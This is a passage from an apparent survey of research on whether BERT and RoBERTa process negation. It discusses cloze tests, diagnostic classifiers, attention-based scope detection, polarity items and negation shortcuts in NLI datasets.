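With both "really" and "does", negation barely changed how often BERT-large repeated the verb: every time after the affirmative sentence and 96.3 per cent of the time after the negated one. With neither word, negation reduced the repetition rate from 24.6 to 3.3 per cent, which looks like a success.

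But in the two sentences without "really", adding "does" raised BERT-large's error rate after a negation from 3.3 to 58.3 per cent. This 55-point increase is larger than the effect of negation in any row. It is also in the wrong direction, because after "Jessica doesn't like to draw", an emphatic "does" signals a contrast, which should make "draw" even less likely.

The figures also show how much the mismatched wording in the original design could exaggerate the effect of negation. If BERT-large's affirmative items contain "really" and its negated items do not, the repetition rates are 99.6 and 3.3 per cent, a gap of 96.3 points. When the wording matches, the gap is never more than 33.5 points. For RoBERTa-large, a large gap remains when both sentences contain "really", so the mismatch alone can't explain its sensitivity to negation. The size of the effect still ranges from 7 to 69 points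 depending on two small words that are irrelevant to what Jessica dislikes.

These figures are for the models as released, so they aren't a direct retest of the further-trained RoBERTa-large that had an error rate of 8 per cent.

Kletz and colleagues identified another weakness, which affects how to interpret BERT-large's apparent success. In about three-quarters of its affirmative items with neither "really" nor "does", BERT-large did not repeat the verb. A negation therefore had no repetition to prevent, but the scoring still counts the matching negated items as correct. One of their examples uses the odd verb "pad". Given that Maria, a doctor, tries to pad as often as possible, the model's top prediction for what she likes to do was "teach". Given that she doesn't like to pad, the top prediction was "follow". Because the model didn't predict "pad" even without the negation, its absence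 from the second answer is no evidence that the model used the negation.

### The Self-Contained Neg Test

Kletz and colleagues' replacement, the Self-Contained Neg Test, uses one pattern throughout. In the context sentence, a person likes or doesn't like an activity, and in the target sentence, the same person is or isn't happy to do something. This gives four combinations. A fifth version adds "very", which should make little difference.

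| Context sentence | Target sentence | Does repeating "smoke" fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. | She is happy to ___ | Yes |
| Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. | She isn't happy to ___ | No |
| Jessica is a dancer who doesn't like to smoke. | She is happy to ___ | No |
| Jessica is a dancer who doesn't like to smoke. | She isn't happy to ___ | Yes |
| Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. | She is very happy to ___ | Yes |

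Kletz and colleagues kept a verb only if the model repeated it in the fully affirmative version, the first row. For "Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke", both BERT models completed "She is happy to" with "smoke", so their test sets included that item. RoBERTa-base predicted "dance" and RoBERTa-large predicted "chat", so theirs did not include it. The researchers tried every suitable verb with 18,200 combinations of name and profession, and kept at most 20 verbs for each combination. This left about 108,000 items for RoBERTa-large and about 360,000 for each of the other three models.

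Because of this selection, the repetition rate in the fully affirmative version is 100 per cent for every model. Kletz and colleagues then measured how far it falls in each of the other versions:

drop = 100 − repetition rate

If a model repeats the verb in 30 per cent of the items in one version, the drop is 70. A good model should have a drop near 100 when one sentence is negative and the other affirmative, because repeating the verb then contradicts the text. The drop should be small in the two control versions.

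One control has a negation in both sentences. If Jessica doesn't like to smoke, it is natural to add that she isn't happy to smoke. A model that just avoided the earlier verb after any "n't" would have a large drop here too, so this control checks whether the model combines the two sentences correctly.

The "very" control accounts for a side effect of how the verbs were selected. Each verb was chosen because it ranked first in one exact wording, sometimes perhaps by a narrow margin, so almost any change to that wording will move some verbs out of first place. The drop for "very" shows roughly how many verbs an ordinary adverb displaces, and "isn't" has to displace clearly more to count as evidence that the model used the negation.

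### Results for the four models

The table shows the drops in percentage points. The first two rows should be high and the last two low.

| Version | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| likes to ... isn't happy to | 3.6 | 44.7 | 27.7 | 64.7 |
| doesn't like to ... is happy to | 1.2 | 16.5 | 66.9 | 82.8 |
| doesn't like to ... isn't happy to (control) | 1.5 | 9.7 | 12.1 | 43.5 |
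| likes to ... is very happy to (control) | 25.5 | 42.9 | 23.3 | 26.0 |

BERT-base repeated the excluded verb in more than 96 per cent of the items with a single negation, and "very" changed its top prediction far more often than "isn't" did.

BERT-large's apparently much better results in the first two rows are weak evidence that it understands negation. Adding "n't" to the target sentence stopped it repeating the verb in 44.7 per cent of items, so Kletz and colleagues count it as passing their basic test. But adding "very", which excludes nothing, had almost the same effect, at 42.9 per cent. Only the 1.8-point difference can plausibly come from the meaning of "n't", and the rest looks like a general sensitivity to changes just before the blank. When the negation was in the context sentence, further from the blank, BERT-large still repeated the excluded verb 83.5 per cent of the time. Its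 low score on the double-negation control is weak evidence too, since a model that nearly always repeats the verb will do well there automatically.

In RoBERTa-base, a negation in the context sentence had a large effect, well above both controls, but a negation in the target sentence had only slightly more effect than "very". Kletz and colleagues give the model's highest drop as 46.7 in their discussion but 66.9 in their results table. The difference between the two positions is clear with either figure.

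RoBERTa-large did best. Both of its drops for a single negation were far larger than its drop for "very". But its drop on the double-negation control was 43.5, so in over two-fifths of these items it stopped predicting a verb that fitted the text. That is a large drop, although Kletz and colleagues describe the model's drops on the controls as small.

Even so, the double-negation items contain some of the best evidence in the model's favour. When the first sentence said that Jessica doesn't like to smoke and the second said that she "is happy to" do something, RoBERTa-large repeated the excluded verb in 17.2 per cent of items. Changing "is" to "isn't" raised repetition to 56.5 per cent. After an affirmative first sentence, the same change lowered repetition from 100 to 35.3 per cent. The effect of the second negation depended on the first, as it should, which would not happen if the model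 treated "n't" only as a signal to avoid the earlier verb.

RoBERTa-base showed the same reversal. Its repetition rate rose from 33.1 to 87.9 per cent when the second negation was added to a negated context. The rate rose only slightly in BERT-large, from 83.5 to 90.3 per cent, and did not rise in BERT-base.

### Same person or someone else

A model can use the exclusion only if it connects "she" with Jessica. If it treats them as two people, repeating the verb is not an error. Kletz and colleagues therefore built further versions that replaced the pronoun with a name. One uses the same name twice, as in "Judith is a diplomat who likes to drink. Judith really likes to ___". In the others, the second sentence is about someone else, so a negation in the first sentence should have little effect.

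When both sentences used the same name, a negation in the context produced a drop of 64.1 for RoBERTa-large. When the names differed, the drop was only 1.9 for names of the same gender and 10.8 for names of different genders. This result comes from a better-controlled design and agrees with the results on Gubelmann and Handschuh's Cleopatra items. However, the set of items with different names is small, and only about 4,400 items with two names of the same gender passed the selection, because RoBERTa-large seldom repeated the verb for a new person in the first place.

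For BERT-large, a negation in the target sentence produced a drop of 41.1 with the same name and 44.7 to 47.9 with a different one. So "n't" had much the same effect whether or not the sentences were about one person, and "very" had almost as strong an effect. This is further evidence that the wording disturbed the model's prediction and that the exclusion contributed little to the drop.

RoBERTa-base's earlier success largely disappeared in these versions. Its drop for a negation in the context was 66.9 with a pronoun but only 12.6 with the name repeated. People usually switch to a pronoun when they mention someone again, so the model may have treated the repeated name as referring to a second person. Or it may have connected the two names but failed to use the negation. Kletz and colleagues say their data cannot distinguish these explanations.

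### How far RoBERTa-large's result goes

RoBERTa-large's results refute the general claim that masked language models ignore "not". Its predictions changed depending on whether a negation was present, whether it was combined with a second negation, and whom it concerned. A neutral adverb had a much smaller effect. Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2025), in *Polarity inversion operators in PLM*, later cited both context tests as showing that certain models can take negation into account.

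The model did not use the exclusion reliably. In the stricter test, it ranked the excluded verb first in 17.2 per cent of items when the negation was in the context sentence and in 35.3 per cent when it was in the target sentence. These rates come from verbs that the model was already inclined to repeat, so they are not error rates for ordinary text. They do show that a model can use a negation in most cases and still contradict it in many others.

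Some of those repetitions may not be errors, because "happy to" can mean "willing to". Someone who doesn't like to drive may still be happy to drive a friend home. The newer test is better controlled, but it excludes the verb slightly less strictly than Gubelmann and Handschuh's wording, in which Jessica doesn't like to draw but does like to do something else.

The control word "very" appears only in the target sentence, so RoBERTa-large's highest drop, 82.8, cannot be compared with the effect of a neutral change to the context sentence. The results for a different person partly make up for this, because "doesn't" in the context had little effect when it concerned someone else. The test also covers only one sentence pattern, one contracted form of "not" and, for the RoBERTa models, 106 possible verbs. It provides no evidence about "never", "unable" or an exclusion stated several paragraphs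 earlier. One remark about the weather caused trouble in Gubelmann and Handschuh's experiment, which is a reason not to assume that the models would do as well on longer texts.

The result also doesn't explain why isolated sentences are so difficult. RoBERTa-large itself does poorly on them, ranking the recorded answer first almost as often in Rezaei and Blanco's negated queries as in the affirmative ones. The same model can therefore use "doesn't" in a text about an invented dancer but largely fail to use "not" in a sentence about a known fact. Gubelmann and Handschuh would attribute the difference to the missing context, but stored facts that outweigh the negation would produce it too. A test could separate these explanations by stating an exclusion that conflicts with the stored facts, for example in a story about an island where the birds cannot fly, but neither of the two tests includes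 such items.

Adding text before a negated fact does not always help. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) placed the affirmative version of a statement before the negated one, in effect "Baseball is a type of sport. Baseball isn't a type of ___". The generative models gave wrong completions much more often than without the first sentence, and adding a linking word such as "therefore" did not help. Because the two sentences contradict each other, the result is weak evidence about how models use a coherent context. It shows, however, that the tendency to copy, which RoBERTa-large mostly overcame in the items about Jessica, can make errors under negation more frequent.

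## Whether a trace of "not" can be read from a model's internal vectors

BERT and RoBERTa often make the same prediction about a known fact whether or not the sentence contains "not". The influence of "not" may fade before it reaches the blank, or the vectors may still contain information about it that hardly affects the prediction. Cloze tests can't distinguish these possibilities because they measure only predictions. Diagnostic classifiers can detect "not" from the vectors of other words in the sentence with accuracy well above chance, but that alone doesn't show that the model uses the information.

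### Training a diagnostic classifier

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether BERT's vector for "playing" differs between "The boy is playing the piano" and "The boy is not playing the piano". The researcher collects the verb's vector from many such sentences and labels each vector 1 if the sentence contains "not" and 0 if it doesn't. The simplest classifier is logistic regression. For a vector **h**, it computes

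P("not" is present) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(**w**·**h** + *b*)))

Here **w** is a list of weights, one for each number in **h**, and **w**·**h** multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts only **w** and the constant *b*.

BERT-base's vectors have 768 numbers, but two are enough for an example. Let **w** = (2, −1) and *b* = 0. If the verb's vector **h** in the negated sentence is (1.5, 0.5), then **w**·**h** = 2.5 and the probability that the sentence contains "not" is 92 per cent. If **h** in the affirmative sentence is (−0.5, 1), then **w**·**h** = −2 and the probability is 12 per cent, so the classifier is right both times. The researcher then measures its accuracy on vectors that it did not see in training, where guessing would give 50 per cent if half the sentences contain "not".

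Some researchers use a small neural network instead. It computes many weighted sums of the vector, sets the negative ones to zero, and combines the rest, so it can find patterns that a single weighted sum would miss. It can also memorise more of its training examples.

The classifier doesn't receive the vector for "not", because that would make the task trivial. Any information about "not" in the vector for "playing" must have come through self-attention.

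### Traces in the verb, subject and object

Celikkanat, Virpioja and colleagues (2020), in *Tracking the Traces of Passivization and Negation in Contextualized Representations*, trained logistic regression on BERT-base's vectors for the main verb, its subject and its object. They used 1,000 sentence pairs made from templates and 400 from SICK, a crowdsourced collection. The sentences in each pair differed only in negation. All occurrences of each word went into either the training set or the test set, so the classifier couldn't succeed by remembering particular words. The table gives its accuracy in per cent.

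| BERT-base layer | Verb, templates | Subject, templates | Object, templates | Verb, SICK | Subject, SICK | Object, SICK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 86 | 77 | 83 | 69 | 70 |
| 6 | 100 | 98 | 88 | 97 | 82 | 88 |
| 12 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 92 | 80 | 89 |

The trace is strongest in the verb, but the nouns also carry one, even though "boy" and "piano" mean the same in both sentences. Inserting "not" also moves every later word to the right. BERT's vectors contain information about position, so this shift could have helped the classifier with verbs and objects, but it can't explain the results for subjects, which come before "not".

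Celikkanat and colleagues then tried to remove the trace with a method called iterative nullspace projection. It subtracts from each vector the part that the classifier relies on:

**h**′ = **h** − ((**w**·**h**) / (**w**·**w**)) **w**

In the two-number example, the vectors become (0.5, 1) and (0.3, 0.6). Both give **w**·**h**′ = 0, so the classifier outputs 50 per cent for each. But the vectors still differ, so a new classifier might learn to separate them. The method therefore trains a new classifier on the altered vectors, removes what that classifier relies on, and repeats. After two rounds, accuracy on BERT's vectors was about 50 per cent at every layer measured.

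The removal worked less well on other sentences. When the researchers learned the removal from the template sentences and applied it to SICK, a new classifier could still detect negation in BERT's vectors, mostly with fairly high accuracy. It transferred better to SICK in the encoders of two machine translation models. Some of what the classifiers detected in BERT was therefore specific to one type of sentence, and high accuracy on one dataset is not evidence of a general marker for negation.

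### Detecting "not" from a random word

Kletz, Candito and Amsili (2023), in *Probing structural constraints of negation in Pretrained Language Models*, tested how far the trace of "not" spreads to other tokens in a sentence. They took 40,000 sentences with exactly one "not" and 40,000 without any from a large corpus of American English, and picked one token at random from each. They excluded "not" itself, the pieces of contractions such as "don't", and any auxiliary verb that could form such a contraction. They then trained a small neural network on 64,000 of the sentences to predict from the chosen token's vector whether the sentence contained "not", and tested it on the other 16,000.

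Accuracy was between 72 and 77 per cent for the two sizes of BERT and RoBERTa, against 50 per cent for guessing. These figures are lower than those of Celikkanat and colleagues, but the task is harder, because a random token may be far from "not" or only weakly related to it.

They are also harder to interpret. The sentences with "not" differed in other words from those without it, so the classifier could have learned which words tend to accompany "not". Minimal pairs rule this out because they differ only in "not".

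Kletz and colleagues then tested whether the trace follows the scope of the negation. In one of their examples, "I see I don't know anyone here, I must leave", the scope covers "I ... know anyone here" but not "I see" or "I must leave". Words inside the scope are usually closer to "not", so they could carry a stronger trace for that reason alone. The researchers therefore compared words at the same distance from "not", such as the fifth token after it, which falls inside the scope in some sentences and outside it in others.

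The test used about 34,000 sentences. Accuracy fell as words got further from "not", but at almost every distance the classifier detected "not" more often from words inside its scope than from words outside it, by 2.6 to 3.5 percentage points on average. Part of this difference may be due to words such as "anyone", which appeared inside the scope in every test sentence and are themselves a clue that a sentence contains a negation.

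### "Any" and "some"

Words such as "any" and "anyone" are negative polarity items, which normally need a negation or a similar expression, called a licensor. "Sam didn't find any books" is acceptable because "n't" licenses "any", but "Sam found any books" is not. "Some" is a positive polarity item, which fits more naturally in an affirmative sentence such as "Sam found some books".

A licensor also has to be in the right place. "Any book was not found by Sam" is unacceptable even though it contains "not", because the subject is outside the licensing scope, the area where "not" permits "any". This scope is smaller than the scope of the negation, which includes the subject.

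Polarity items can be used to test whether the vectors reflect a grammatical consequence of "not" as well as its presence. Kletz and colleagues masked "any", "some" or one of their compounds, such as "anywhere" and "somewhere", in sentences. They then trained a classifier to tell from the vector of another random token whether the masked word belonged to the "any" group or the "some" group. The table compares the two experiments. It gives accuracy in per cent and the advantage inside the scope of "not", at equal distances from it, in percentage points.

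| Measure | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting "not", accuracy | 74.3 | 73.1 | 72.1 | 76.6 |
| Detecting "not", advantage inside scope | 3.0 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| "Any" or "some", accuracy | 64.2 | 63.7 | 56.6 | 68.6 |
| "Any" or "some", advantage inside scope | 7.4 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 8.7 |

The lower accuracy for "any" and "some" is unsurprising, because many sentences allow either ("Did you buy any milk?" and "Did you buy some milk?"). The advantage inside the scope was much larger than before for BERT-base and RoBERTa-large, but not for the other two models.

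The advantage also appeared outside the licensing scope, for words before "not", where "any" would be unacceptable. This suggests that the models did not follow the grammar of "any" closely. However, the trace lasted longer within the licensing scope. For RoBERTa-large, accuracy was below 70 per cent four tokens before "not" but still above 70 per cent eight tokens after it.

### Negation scope or clause boundaries

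The scope of "not" often coincides with a clause. A model that mixed information more freely within clauses than between them would produce a stronger trace inside the scope, even if it treated "not" like any other word. Kletz and colleagues tested for this effect by training classifiers to detect four ordinary words in RoBERTa-large's vectors. They compared tokens in the same clause as the word with tokens in other clauses, up to eight tokens away. The first column of figures gives accuracy on a balanced test set, and the next two give accuracy on sentences that all contain the word.

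| Word | Overall accuracy (%) | Same clause (%) | Other clause (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| house | 79.1 | 83.7 | 79.0 | 4.7 |
| often | 77.1 | 82.0 | 76.5 | 5.5 |
| big | 75.2 | 80.5 | 79.4 | 1.1 |
| wrote | 81.2 | 85.7 | 82.4 | 3.3 |

For "not", accuracy was 76.6 per cent and the difference was 2.6 points. So "not" was no easier to detect than "house", and its advantage inside the scope was smaller than that of three of the four ordinary words inside their clause. The differences aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers defined negation scope slightly more narrowly than a clause. Still, a general sensitivity to clauses is enough to explain RoBERTa-large's apparent tracking of negation scope.

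The control did not cover the experiment with "any" and "some", where RoBERTa-large's advantage of 8.7 points was larger than every advantage in the table. That result may reflect something specific to negation. But tokens inside the scope were usually in the same clause as the masked word, so clause boundaries could have contributed there as well.

Sentences in which the scope of "not" can differ from the clause containing it would be a better test. Kletz and colleagues give the example "Kim did not go to the party because Bob was there". If Kim stayed away to avoid Bob, the negation covers only the first clause. If Kim went for some other reason, it covers the second clause too. A model that tracked scope would need to represent the two readings differently, although the words and clauses are the same.

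### Five methods, five pictures

Results about polarity items also depend on the method. In *Investigating BERT's Knowledge of Language*, Warstadt, Cao and colleagues (2019) applied five methods to the same set of 136,000 generated sentences. The set covered nine kinds of licensing environment, including "not", "no", "only", questions and conditionals. The sentences varied in whether they contained a licensor, whether they contained "any" or "ever", and whether that word was in the licensor's scope.

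| Method | Requirement | Result for BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability judgement | After fine-tuning, label each sentence acceptable or unacceptable | Perfect on the environment used in training, but weaker on some new ones |
| Strict minimal pairs | Label both sentences in a pair correctly | Weaker when the pair differs in the licensor or scope |
| Lenient minimal pairs | Give the acceptable sentence the higher score | Nearly perfect |
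| Cloze test | Without fine-tuning, prefer the word that makes the sentence acceptable | 76 to 93 per cent when the choice is between "any" or "ever" and an ordinary word, more variable for licensors |
| Diagnostic classifier | Detect the licensor, the polarity item or the scope relation from frozen vectors | Nearly perfect for the presence of a licensor, inconsistent for scope |

The strict and lenient measures differ in much the same way as accuracy and sensitivity do. A model can score the acceptable sentence higher than its partner and still label both unacceptable. A researcher using only the lenient measure would conclude that BERT's knowledge of polarity items was almost complete.

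The diagnostic classifier's success at detecting a licensor is weak evidence about BERT. Warstadt and colleagues found that a baseline that combined fixed word vectors and ignored word order also scored almost perfectly on the same task. BERT's vectors did better at showing whether "any" or "ever" was in the licensor's scope, which requires at least some information about word order. Staliūnaitė and Iacobacci, in *Compositional and Lexical Semantics in RoBERTa, BERT and DistilBERT*, interpret these findings as a sign that BERT relies more on word order than on sentence structure.

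The cloze results look more promising because they concern BERT's own predictions. They suggest that BERT uses "not" to predict grammatical words, but they don't show how much adding "not" changes its preference for "any". BERT did especially well with "not" when it had to choose between a licensor and an ordinary word in a sentence containing a polarity item, but a model that always preferred "not" would also pass those items. Similarly, "any" and "ever" were always the wrong choice in the items that compared them with ordinary words, so a model that always avoided them would pass.

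### Attention from a word to its negation cue

BERT-base has 12 attention heads in each of its 12 layers. Each head computes how much every token's new vector should draw on each of the other tokens. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, the weight that token *i* gives to token *j* is

*a*<sub>*ij*</sub> = exp(**q**<sub>*i*</sub>·**k**<sub>*j*</sub>) / Σ<sub>*l*</sub> exp(**q**<sub>*i*</sub>·**k**<sub>*l*</sub>)

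where **q** and **k** are vectors that the head computes from each token's current vector. Zhao and Bethard (2020), in *How does BERT's attention change when you fine-tune?*, tested whether any head links words to the cue that negates them. They counted a head as marking a word as in scope if the word's largest attention weight went to the negation cue. This needs no extra classifier, so there is nothing to memorise the answers.

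They compared the heads' choices with scope annotations in Sherlock Holmes stories, using F1, which combines precision (the share of marked words that were in scope) with recall (the share of in-scope words that the head marked). The average head scored 9.0 out of 100. The best, in layer 8, scored 53.8, with a precision of 76.2 and a recall of 41.5. That head also scored best on a set of product and film reviews, so its result on the stories was probably not luck.

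Before fine-tuning, the best head in BERT-base scored 53.8, only slightly better than the 50.7 that comes from marking every word as in scope. The best heads in BERT-large and the two RoBERTa models scored between 31 and 41. They were more precise than that baseline but missed most of the words in scope. So one head in BERT-base partly tracks negation scope, and the evidence for the other models is weaker.

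Zhao and Bethard also fine-tuned the models to mark negation scope. They reasoned that if a model relied on this attention pattern, the training should strengthen it. The best BERT-base head's score rose from about 53 to 67.7 after scope training, but stayed at about 53 after training on arbitrary labels. Averaged over all heads, only BERT-base and RoBERTa-base improved more with scope training than with arbitrary labels.

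The large models learned to mark scope at least as well, with F1 scores of about 95, so they probably relied on something other than this pattern. BERT-base reached 92.8, close to the 92.4 that *NegBERT* (2019) reports for a similar system on the same stories. A fine-tuned encoder can therefore mark scope accurately, but it may have learned much of that ability during fine-tuning.

Marking scope and answering questions correctly are also different abilities. Staliūnaitė and Iacobacci used a scope detector built on BERT to find questions whose answers fell within the scope of a negation. A separate BERT model, fine-tuned to answer questions, had an F1 score of 68.9 on these questions, compared with 76.9 overall. In one example passage, something looked like a bird's belly but was not one, and a bottle floated there. A model that misses the negation answers "a bird's belly" when asked what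 looked like a bird's belly.

### Checking for memorisation

The arbitrary labels in Zhao and Bethard's experiment come from an idea in Hewitt and Liang (2019), *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their control task is a form of the random-label check for memorisation. It gives every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so that "boy" might always be 1 and "piano" always 0. Hewitt and Liang defined

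selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested this by training classifiers to identify parts of speech from ELMo's vectors. Logistic regression reached 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. The two classifiers were about equally accurate on the real task, but the network could have achieved its score largely by memorising words. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units gave an accuracy of 97.2 and raised selectivity to 16.6.

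Selectivity is still a standard check, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends caution when it is low. However, *Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that random labels don't fully isolate the classifier's contribution, because a model's vectors may also help with the control task. For example, vectors that make it easy to identify each word also make it easier to look up that word's random label.

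Celikkanat and colleagues tested their classifier on words that never appeared in its training, so memorisation of this kind is not a serious worry for their results. A classifier that had memorised a random label for each training word would have no label for the test words, and its accuracy on a control task should therefore be about 50 per cent.

Kletz and colleagues used a larger classifier, with two hidden layers of 450 units, and did not separate the words in this way. However, they also tried networks with as few as 20 units in a layer, and accuracy changed by less than one point at all but the highest learning rate, so the results don't seem to depend on a large capacity to memorise.

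A control task based on random word labels would not detect other shortcuts, such as recognising words that often occur with "not". The control has to match the suspected shortcut. For example, in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the suspected shortcut was a vector's position in a chain of reasoning, so the control labels depended on position. A simple check for Kletz and colleagues' sentences would be to delete "not" and run the sentence again. If the classifier still detected a negation, it must have relied on the other words.

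### How predictions can stay the same when "not" is detectable

Even if a classifier passes all these checks, the model may not use the information the classifier detects. A comparison of the same four models on two tests suggests that some don't. Classifiers detected "not" slightly better from BERT-base's vectors than from RoBERTa-base's (74.3 against 72.1 per cent). But when Kletz and colleagues tested whether the models used an exclusion stated in the context sentence, BERT-base repeated the excluded verb almost every time, while RoBERTa-base did so in only about a third of items.

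A classifier can detect "not" in a model's internal vectors even when the word barely changes the model's prediction. Suppose the vector at the blank is (3, 0) in "A robin is a ___" and (3, 1) in "A robin is not a ___". A classifier can detect "not" perfectly from the second number. Suppose also that the score for "bird" is the first number, and the score for "tree" is 0.2 times the first number plus 0.3 times the second. "Bird" scores 3 in both sentences, while "tree" scores 0.6 without "not" and 0.9 with it. If these are the only two possible words, the probability of "bird" falls only from 92 to 89 per cent.

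More generally, suppose that each word's score is the product **u**·**h** of a word-specific list of weights **u** and the vector at the blank, and that adding "not" changes that vector by **δ**. The difference between the two scores then changes by

(**u**<sub>tree</sub> − **u**<sub>bird</sub>)·**δ**

This can be close to zero even when **δ** is large and consistent enough for a classifier to detect. BERT's output layer includes a further transformation, but the same thing can happen there. The classifier's weights are trained to detect "not", whereas BERT's output weights are trained to predict words.

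In 2025, Kletz and colleagues compared BERT-large's vectors for the same verb in affirmative and negated versions of about 15,000 sentences. The vectors were very similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.50 for different words in the same sentence. A classifier could still tell which version a verb came from about 96 per cent of the time, even for verbs it had not seen in training. However, a cloze prediction comes from the vector at the blank, where the trace may be weaker than at the verb.

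### Removing or changing the trace

Researchers can test whether a model uses a piece of information by changing that information and checking how the predictions change. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed removing a property from the vectors and testing word prediction again. In their experiments on BERT, a classifier's ability to detect a property did not correlate with that property's importance for predicting words.

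For negation, such a test could start with Ettinger's robin sentences or the items about Jessica. The researcher would remove the trace of "not" from the vectors at some layer, run the remaining layers, and compare the probabilities before and after. If the relative probabilities of "bird" and "tree" stayed the same, the removed information was not affecting them. If they changed, the researcher would still need to repeat the test with an equally large but unrelated part of the vectors removed, because any damage to the vectors might alter the predictions.

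Celikkanat and colleagues removed the trace of "not" from BERT's internal vectors and showed that their classifier could no longer find it, but they did not test BERT's word predictions afterwards. Their method also removes only what a weighted sum can detect, so the remaining layers might still recover some information about "not".

Kletz and colleagues' 2025 experiment came closer by strengthening the trace instead of removing it. They trained a network, the Negator, to turn a vector from an affirmative sentence into the vector that BERT-large would produce if the sentence were negated. They then applied the Negator to the vector at the blank in negated factual queries, just before the output layer. If the trace was too weak to affect the predictions, strengthening it should have helped.

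It helped a little. On negated T-REx queries, BERT-large still ranked the original true answer first 54.5 per cent of the time, down from 57.7 per cent. Both figures are far above those in earlier studies, probably because the researchers had to rebuild the dataset, so only the change is informative. For "Birds cannot ___", the probability of "fly" fell from 76 to 33 per cent, but it was still the top prediction.

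Applying the Negator five times cut the T-REx error rate to 19.8 per cent, but many of the new predictions made little sense. The top completion of "Birds cannot" became "property", and that of "Lexus is not owned by" became "it". The repeated changes had evidently damaged other information in the vectors, so much of the drop in errors may have occurred because BERT could no longer retrieve the fact, not because it used "not" better.

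## Drawing inferences from negated sentences after fine-tuning

Researchers often use natural language inference (NLI) to test what inferences fine-tuned encoders draw from negated sentences. Each example pairs a premise with a hypothesis, and the model labels the pair "entailment", "contradiction" or, if the premise leaves the hypothesis open, "neutral". But a high score on a standard NLI test doesn't show that a model handles negation. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, fine-tuned BERT-base on SNLI, a large collection of examples based on image captions. The model scored 90.8 per cent on SNLI's own test set, but only 2.2 per cent on simple new items in which "not" changed the correct label.

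### Negation words as a clue to the label

Researchers built SNLI and its successor MultiNLI, which covers more genres, by showing crowd workers a premise and asking them to write one hypothesis that was definitely true, one that was possibly true and one that was definitely false. An easy way to write a false hypothesis is to add a negation. Given "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock", one worker wrote "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks".

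Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, measured how well such habits predict the labels. They trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses only single words and pairs of neighbouring words, on the hypotheses without the premises. Although inference requires a premise, fastText labelled 67.0 per cent of SNLI's test items correctly, compared with 34.3 per cent for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI's two test sets, it scored 53.9 and 52.3 per cent, compared with about 35 per cent for the most common label.

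They then looked for the words responsible, using pointwise mutual information:

PMI(word, label) = log [ P(word, label) / (P(word) P(label)) ]

This is zero when a word and a label are unrelated. Suppose "nobody" appears in 1 per cent of hypotheses, a third of all hypotheses are contradictions, and 90 per cent of the hypotheses with "nobody" are contradictions. The word and the label then occur together in 0.9 per cent of hypotheses, compared with 0.33 per cent if they were unrelated. The ratio is 2.7, and its natural logarithm is about 1. "Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were all strong signs of contradiction. Clues unrelated to negation included the length of the hypothesis and the word "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity. The 67 per cent therefore comes from many clues combined.

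The experiment shows that the data contain a shortcut, but not that any particular encoder uses it. Gururangan and colleagues did find that three pre-BERT NLI models performed much worse where the shortcut failed. The best of them scored 93.4 per cent on the SNLI items that fastText got right and 72.7 per cent on the rest. Deleting the easy examples from the training data might not help. If all the contradictions containing "no" were removed, "no" would become a clue that the label is *not* contradiction.

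### Negations that make no difference

A model can also score well on some benchmarks by ignoring negation. In *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022) examined eight popular datasets covering six tasks. They found that negation was rarer in these datasets than in ordinary English, and that the right answer often didn't depend on it. Models trained on these datasets did substantially worse on items with negation, especially when the negation affected the answer.

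In *A Multilingual Benchmark for Probing Negation-Awareness with Minimal Pairs*, Hartmann, de Lhoneux and colleagues (2021) selected items from XNLI, an NLI test set with the same items in several languages. They removed a negation from each selected item and labelled the result again. The correct label stayed the same in about 31 per cent of pairs in English, and in 28 to 47 per cent in Bulgarian, German, French and Chinese. For example, the premise "The rabbis were not impressed by these signs" entails the hypothesis that the rabbis certainly saw the signs, with or without "not".

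Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020) had earlier made negation matter more often by adding "not" to the main verb of the premise, the hypothesis or both. They turned about 1,500 pairs from three NLI datasets into 4,500 new ones. Hartmann and colleagues matched part of this set with the original examples to form minimal pairs, and the added "not" changed the correct label in 60 per cent of them. Models did worse on the new items than on the negated items already in the datasets.

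### "And false is not true"

Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, began by examining a sample of errors made by a leading NLI model. In 13 per cent of them, a negation word seemed to have led the model to wrongly answer "contradiction". For example, the premise "Enthusiasm for Disney's Broadway production of The Lion King dwindles" entails the hypothesis that people no longer attended the show enthusiastically, but the model labelled the pair a contradiction.

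To test this on a large scale, they added "and false is not true" to every hypothesis in MultiNLI's development set. One hypothesis became "The country's history has been turbulent and false is not true". The added words are always true, so the longer hypothesis is true in exactly the same situations as the original, and the correct label can't change.

When Naik and colleagues added a negated ending to the test sentences, the best model's accuracy fell from 74.2 to 39.5 per cent, close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing. Adding "and true is true", which has no negation, lowered it to 47.2 per cent, accounting for 27 points of the 35-point fall. This weakens the evidence that the model relied on a negation shortcut. Across the six models they tested, the negated ending lowered accuracy by only 3 to 10 points more than the affirmative one. As Hartmann and colleagues point out, the extra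 mistakes were also mostly "neutral" answers and not "contradiction", perhaps because the added words made the two sentences less alike. The test mainly measured how badly an odd ending disrupts a model. Naik and colleagues' models predate BERT, but Hartmann and colleagues cite later work in which BERT-style models also did poorly on the test.

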